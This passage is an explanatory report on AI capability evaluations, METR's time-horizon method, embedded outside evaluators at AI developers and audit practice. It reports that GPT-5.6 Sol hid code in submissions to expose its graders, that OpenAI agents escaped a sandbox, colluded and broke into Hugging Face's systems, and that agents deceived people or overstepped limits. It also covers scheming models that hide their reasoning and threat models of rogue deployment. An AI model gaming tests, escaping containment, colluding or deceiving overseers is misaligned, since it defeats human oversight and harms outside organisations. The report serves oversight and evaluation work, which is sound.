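OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models through Codex at least once, which makes sense because many customers use them that way. It also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing programming agents from different companies. That comparison might not be neutral, since OpenAI's models may have been trained more with Codex than other companies' models have.

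### The same hacking test at different budgets

UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks such as the one Kimi K3 took over in one of ten attempts. The gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites came from raising the token budget on these ranges tenfold, to 100 million. The models were still improving at that budget, so even the higher result is a lower bound on their ability. A committee deciding on safeguards would have to ask whether a real attacker could pay for more tokens.

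The token budget can also affect how far apart models appear. The Decoder describes a UK AISI chart on which older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest climb steeply beyond a million tokens. If testers stopped every model at a million tokens, they would apply the same limit to all but hide much of the newer models' advantage. UK AISI also found that models solved about 8% of its private hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

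UK AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness when it calculates its own version of the time horizon for hacking. It acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, and without the token limit the models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the models comparable, but results from larger budgets are more useful for a release decision because attackers can use more than 2.5 million tokens.

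### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. The original suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest takes three seconds and requires the model to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task requires it to greatly speed up a program for testing trading strategies without breaking anything.

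The human times come from professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which a single slow attempt affects less than an ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). Where METR has no usable human time, researchers estimate one.

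The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t ÷ h is 1 and p is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

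Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Under the formula, the odds equal (h ÷ t)^β. The odds fall by a factor of 16 as the task length rises by the same factor, so β is 1. For the short tasks, h ÷ 0.5 = 4, so the horizon is two hours.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. For 80%, the formula is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or half an hour in this example. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Someone who needs dependable work would care more about the 80% figure, while an attacker who can tolerate failures might be content with 50%.

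A model with a two-hour horizon has, on average, an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take people two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than people do, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

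The horizon also depends on which people METR times. Like new employees, they have little background on each task. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours could take an insider 7 to 24 minutes.

### From the trend chart to a risk judgment

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. METR keeps a public version of this chart. Some of the models it tests come from companies, such as DeepSeek, that play no part in the work. For others, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a partnership with the developer.

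In November 2025 METR used the same measurement to judge the risk from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement in line with the trend. The public chart would reveal a sudden jump, but it is less useful for spotting danger that arrives through steady progress, since a model can be exactly on an exponential trend and still be the first dangerous one.

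The result also depends on what counts as a success. When METR excluded successes achieved by cheating, its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review those attempts.

A few changed verdicts can matter this much because the longest tasks strongly influence the curve. In the invented example, suppose reviewers find that 15 of every 100 attempts at the eight-hour tasks succeeded only by cheating. The success rate on those tasks drops from 20% to 5%, and the horizon falls from two hours to about 73 minutes.

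Marking every detected cheat as a failure works well for a public ranking, provided that METR treats all models alike. It is harder for a release committee to use the result, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to do the task without it. The corrected time horizon could therefore understate what the model can do.

This uncertainty was especially large when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

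METR had mainly set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied mostly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below even the lower High threshold.

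### What saturation has done to the time horizon

METR had already enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The improvement did not last long. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

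The formula shows why. Suppose another invented model completes 95% of half-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. The fitted curve falls to 50% at about 94 hours. If the model had completed 75% of the eight-hour tasks instead of 80%, its horizon would be about 42 hours, less than half as long.

Even very easy tasks can distort the estimate. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, although it had failed some. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because, with no failures on the short tasks, the curve could drop more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, so a company could report the same change as an improvement or a decline depending on the success rate it chose.

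The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In November, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

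If METR overestimates the human times for all its tasks by the same factor, every model's time horizon is too long, but the order of the models and the rate of growth stay the same. Such an error does little harm to a public comparison, but in a release decision it could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold set in hours.

The growth rate of AI time horizons also needs careful reading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

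Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR's 20 November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks are closer to the work that would speed up AI research, but people have to judge the results, so scoring is slower and harder to repeat consistently.

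The gap between test tasks and real work could be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These horizons are inferred from models' scores on a general index, so the comparison is stronger evidence against extrapolating from the chart than against METR's own measurements. A committee judging the risk of automated research would still do better to look at the internal work.

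### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's virology test resembles the invented laboratory test on which a model scored 62 out of 100. Its questions cover laboratory methods and how to find out why an experiment failed. Virology experts wrote and reviewed them, leaving out explicitly hazardous material but including knowledge that could help with both research and misuse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the other 107.

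That low expert score leaves room to distinguish between strong models and makes the results easy to explain to the public. But beating the experts does not by itself mean that a model has crossed a biological threshold. OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice, who may be unable to put even a correct answer into practice. The Beam report describes the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

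Beam's developers use the test for public comparison and place their model among the highest performers. They ran only the text questions, so its score is not comparable with results on the full test. With 107 questions, about as many as in the invented laboratory test, gaps of a few points between models again mean little.

OpenAI's biology testers evaluate models both with and without safeguards, so one model can get two virology scores. A reader who finds only one score in a system card or ranking needs to know whether the safeguards were on.

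The test also becomes less useful once a developer has made the decision it was meant to inform. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the smallest and cheapest. A few more points on a virology exam would not change that classification, so it is more useful to test the safeguards or the next threshold. The Beam report includes a related exam, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Its subject is more directly related to the danger, but it too tests knowledge of methods and troubleshooting.

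### Training towards the test, leaks and worn-out thresholds

Using the same test for public comparison and release decisions gives developers conflicting incentives. A high public score attracts customers and investors, while a score below a threshold makes a release easier. A company might train its models on tasks like those in the test to raise the public score, which would exaggerate their general ability. Or it might make little effort to elicit a model's full ability so that the model is easier to release, which would hide some of that ability.

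*How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could use METR's published task descriptions to choose training material. By its count, the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from hacking contests, so practice on such contests could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

Published or leaked tasks can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination that also affected SWE-bench. About 15% of METR's suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks in machine-learning research. When METR excluded the public tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR considers the high scores legitimate because the model is also unusually good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. This explanation is reasonable, but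 METR would not have had to rely on Anthropic's word if the tasks had been private.

When a model saturates a test, there can be little evidence left for deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, and Anthropic based its decision on automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked how likely the model was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "<50%". Five employees initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant.

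In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied substantially on outside evidence, including its own evaluations and the months of public use since the release. It had not measured the model's time horizon for this review, so a result from the public chart later became evidence in a risk assessment. But that result was the 12-hour estimate, which had an upper limit of 66 hours and came from a test nearing the top of the range it could measure.

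Keeping tasks private protects against leaks and direct training but limits outside scrutiny. As a compromise, METR publishes its analysis code and raw results but withholds most of the tasks. Outsiders can recalculate the horizons, as ErnestScribbler did, but they cannot check the private tasks for the kinds of faults that OpenAI's engineers found in SWE-bench.

Version numbers help when a test's tasks change, because the same model can then get a different score. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes on the first version of METR's suite to 214 minutes on version 1.1. If a safety framework had set a threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it only because METR changed its test. A framework that uses such a score therefore has to name the version, and the developer has to retest older models before comparing them with new ones. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models, partly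 because some of the others were no longer available.

Testers can also report two results, one from a shared setup and one from the strongest credible elicitation. This adds work to a process that already takes METR at least one to two weeks, which is all the time some outside testers get before a release. With both results, readers would not have to use one number both to compare models and to judge whether to release one.

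## Outside evaluators who assess the company from inside

Most outside evaluators test a single model shortly before its release. In 2026 some also began to assess the company behind the model. They wanted to know which models its staff used internally, what those models could access, and whether anyone would notice if one misbehaved.

### What a test of the finished model misses

Developers use their strongest models for their own research and operations, often long before customers get them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model whose goals differ from its developer's could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with its successor's training. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

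The danger also depends on the company's procedures. Suppose two companies use the same model. One confines it to a sealed environment and has staff check suspicious actions within the hour. The other gives it the passwords to the training system and checks once a week. Any test of the model gives the same result for both companies, but the second company is running a much larger risk.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), warns that signs of scheming can increase during training and then vanish before a model is finished, because it learns to make its reasoning sound innocuous. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, the rewards the model received, and the developer's response to warning signs.

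In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A pre-release test would therefore never have covered it. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and in August news organisations reported a similar case at Meta.

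Outsiders could learn little about such events by asking. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, had asked Anthropic for its incident logs and for the number of times in the past year that a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment. On 2 September he complained that the company had provided neither.

### METR's risk report on four companies

METR tried the broader approach before any of these incidents became public. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's unedited reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving.

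METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve the text. Companies did have that right under some of METR's earlier agreements.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

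METR judged means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. When judging motive, METR gave more weight to real incidents than to staged demonstrations. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Opportunity depended on whether the company's safeguards would stop an attempt.

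METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Those limits depend heavily on the agents' weakness in stealth and strategy, so they will no longer hold once a better model overcomes that weakness. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

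METR acknowledges that it made compromises. Any company could withdraw without this being made public until it had approved the disclosure of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. It set a fairly high bar for disputing removals and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR explains that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies.

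Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons between companies hurts readers more, because a customer or regulator would want to know whether one company's safeguards were much worse than the others'.

### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

The risk report also drew on the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. An Anthropic employee had started the project separately from the risk report. The researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, although METR judged that they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

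Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of hearing about it. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal process for cases where Anthropic declines to fix a fault. The assessment improved Anthropic's safeguards because the company chose to respond.

The other early assessment followed the Hugging Face incident. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

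OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, from which nearly all the data came. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added by OpenAI, about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the break-in reached, or whether the planned repairs would work. Although the investigators worked inside the company, they assessed the agents' behaviour, not the company's procedures.

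The visit was supposed to last two days. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they described the gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. METR believes the additional data greatly strengthened the report.

The investigators still could not query the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

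OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR also admits that it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

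### Seven questions to settle beforehand

Charnock and colleagues draw on these two pilots, and on inspections in other industries, to work out how a regular arrangement should operate. They list seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle before the work starts.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, security limits on those agents, alignment of the models | All three, as a minimum |
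| How do they gather information? | Internal systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as comparable internal staff |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Where continuous work is not yet feasible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
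| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No one in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually government as a last resort |

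The argument for keeping evaluators at a company continuously is that findings about its safeguards go out of date whenever it gives its agents new tools or changes its monitoring. The US nuclear regulator already keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and the federal bank regulator has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest rotating them or having colleagues outside the company review their findings.

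A developer that chooses the date of each assessment may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits, like those made by nuclear and food inspectors, avoid this problem. But staff at an AI company would have to arrange supervision, equipment and system access at short notice, and a company that takes part voluntarily might refuse the visit.

The recommendations would also require the developer to respond to the findings. A senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing them, and the company would publish which of the evaluators' recommendations it planned to adopt, by when, and why it had declined the rest. Without such a rule, even an evaluator working inside the company could produce something close to a stand-alone result.

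Developers also worry that evaluators may overhear conversations about trade secrets, and that a court may order evaluators to hand over what they learn. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues recommend using company-owned devices, limiting what evaluators can take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. They argue that working on site can be safer than remote testing, which often requires a developer to expose access credentials over the internet.

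Anthropic has experienced this risk, because its incidents took place in outside organisations' test environments. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

### Testing what a developer claims

Apollo Research would begin with the developer's own statements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the result publicly. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently if it is to continue safely:

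- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect subversive reasoning.

An outside evaluator who has only the finished model can look for a tendency to subvert. Checking the other claims requires training records, logs of internal use, and access to the monitoring systems.

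The claim about internal use is especially hard to establish because a single attempt at subversion would make it false. Suppose evaluators read a random sample of 3,000 internal sessions and find no attempts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. If the company's staff had run a million sessions, there could have been 1,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators would recognise any attempt they read, so finding none is much weaker evidence if subversive reasoning is hard to detect.

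When evaluators start from a company's claims, they have something definite to confirm or refute, and the public has something to hold the company to. This approach may also narrow the search, since a developer is unlikely to make claims about a problem it has not thought of. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be free to pursue unexpected findings. Apollo warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

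### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. They want evaluators to be independent and to have full control over what they write. An evaluating organisation should have no other significant business with AI developers, and no payment should depend on its findings. The signatories also want companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

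The signatories' third condition is openness about methods, findings, access and terms, including unfiltered communication with the company's board. Companies could remove information only for a limited time before publication and only to protect specific interests such as security and privacy. Evaluators would need protection from retaliation through lawsuits or loss of funding. Finally, their access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

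These conditions overlap heavily with GovAI's recommendations, partly because some of the same people were involved. Markus Anderljung of GovAI signed the letter and is an author of the paper. Other signatories work for METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which stand to be invited in as evaluators. This doesn't make the conditions wrong, and several of them would make the evaluators' work harder. The AI Evaluator Forum says that embedding should complement rather than replace greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

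### What companies promised in September

That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", in a passage reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks.

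Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would put evaluators inside leading developers, make risk assessments mandatory and let the government block risky training.

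The promises left companies free to choose their evaluators. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic would give wide-ranging access to the organisation that had reviewed OpenAI's incident, while withholding its latest model from UK AISI.

### What they had put into practice by December

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent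 chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the evaluators' conclusions but can require some sensitive material to be redacted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the source of the estimated 1.9-fold speed-up in the dispute over Mythos 5.2. METR could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic used its right of redaction to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

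METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot judge how well it supports the conclusions. This is a serious loss because METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Access to private documents had already revealed a difference in emphasis between the public and private versions of an August report by Anthropic. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible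 that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's statement was literally consistent with its central estimate. However, the company's threshold for automated research involves a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and a reader of the public version could not have known that its estimate was so close to a doubling.

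OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes considerable differences between the agreements. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test the four claims about subversion, in nearly the form that Apollo had proposed, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date (training in which the model learns from rewards). It also plans a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

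Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent evaluation. He also notes a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The public cannot treat an organisation that helps a developer debug its training as a check on that developer, though the organisation may do valuable safety work.

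Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. OpenAI gives each organisation access to "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on the project. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. By December, both companies had outsiders at work or under agreement, but OpenAI's arrangement was closer to a set of defined projects than to the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

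### Objections to invited evaluators

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because the two are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they are auditing. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

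The usual remedies are to disclose such ties, rotate staff, and make evaluators wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. Charnock and colleagues think a blanket ban on people with connections to developers would be impractical, because so few people have the necessary skills. These measures address personal loyalty, but not METR's need to be invited back. METR says this need influenced the design of the risk report and how it handled redactions there and in the OpenAI investigation. Secure funding and several competing evaluators might help, because an evaluator could then survive losing access and another could check its findings.

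Amodei's proposed rule on redaction would let a company remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or a security risk, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. This rule might not have preserved the evidence in METR's November assessment. Almost anything that explains how a company speeds up its research is commercially sensitive, so a developer can follow the rule in good faith and still remove most of the evidence. Another evaluator could read the full evidence and report whether they reached the same conclusion. Charnock and colleagues also propose that, in exceptional cases, a government body should receive a largely unredacted report.

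Expertise is also scarce. METR is working at Anthropic and OpenAI while it continues to test models, and Gyges thinks it has too few staff for the task. Researchers who move into a company's offices are unavailable for other evaluations. Standard contracts and shared methods would save some time, and Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators, but training senior researchers takes years. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

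Evaluators may learn things they cannot report. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safeguard was switched off for a week. To publish this, Apollo would have to find records of it or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn that the safeguard had been off. The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken or careless remarks, but it also means Apollo needs access to written records and logs.

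Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to address through better contracts. Banks cannot dismiss their government supervisors, whereas he argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A company that ended an assessment would attract criticism, which gives it some reason not to. But the evaluators would be comparable to bank supervisors only if a law guaranteed their access, as Amodei proposed in November.

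## How audits use evaluations as evidence, and what laws require

From 2028, Illinois law requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. An audit compares a claim with stated criteria, and a test score is only one piece of the evidence. Access alone does not make an audit reliable, because the auditor still has to find out how the company produced the score before relying on it.

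### Auditing one claim

Suppose the hypothetical developer whose threshold is 60 releases a second model and announces that "the released model was below the threshold". The second model's system card gives a score of 52 out of 100 on the laboratory test. An auditor has three months to check the claim.

She first checks what "the released model" means in the claim. It could be the checkpoint the company tested, the weights it deployed on launch day, or the product as it runs now, with newer tools and instructions. The company confirms that it means the launch-day weights.

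Then she needs criteria. Under the company's safety framework, a model reaches the threshold if it scores 60 or more with its safeguards off, in the strongest setup the company has. The framework doesn't specify whether a single run at 60 is enough or the average of several runs must reach it. She decides to use the average and writes this down before seeing any results, so that neither side can later pick the more convenient reading.

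The company hands over its evidence: test logs, configuration files, a list of checkpoints and the minutes of the release committee. She checks whether the tested and released versions match by comparing the hashes of their weight files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes it. The hashes differ, and the training log shows that the company trained the model for two more weeks after the test, so the 52 belongs to an earlier version.

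To see how much this matters, she draws 40 of the 100 tasks at random and reruns them on the released model in the company's setup. The model solves 23, while the company's records show 21 successes on the same 40 tasks. Chance could easily explain a difference of two, although a sample this small can't rule out a gain of several points.

She also reads the company's transcripts for those 40 tasks. In three of them the search tool failed, and the grading program counted the result as a wrong answer. A search of all 100 transcripts for the same error message finds six cases. Her random sample had about a 4% chance of missing all six, but it would have had a 60% chance of missing a fault that affected only one transcript. When the company repeats the six tasks with a working tool, the earlier version solves four, which raises its score from 52 to 56.

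In an interview, an engineer mentions a run that did not appear in the files. It used three times the token budget and scored 55 even with the faulty tool. The team had treated it as an experiment and never showed it to the release committee. Since the framework refers to the strongest setup, that run should have counted.

The auditor now has the company run the whole test five times on the released weights, with the larger budget and a working tool, while she watches. The scores are 57, 59, 60, 58 and 61. They average 59 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the standard error is 1.6 ÷ √5, or 0.7. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, from 57 to 61. This interval covers only the variation between runs on these 100 tasks, which is the right uncertainty to measure because the framework defines the threshold as a score on this test.

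She concludes that the published 52 was wrong for the released model, that her best estimate is 59, and that she cannot confirm the claim. She has moderate confidence in the 59 because she supervised the runs. She is less confident that there were no other unreported runs, because there she relied on the company's files and what its staff chose to mention.

The company then has to either treat the model as having reached the threshold, as Anthropic did when it could not rule out danger from Claude Opus 4, or build a better case that the model is below the threshold. It also has to correct the system card and say in its framework how many runs count. The auditor returns after three months to check.

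### Four levels of assurance

Readers outside the company most need the auditor's statement of how confident she is, but AI auditors have no common scale for expressing confidence. In other industries, reviewers offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors get | What they can detect | What they can miss |
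|---|---|---|---|---|
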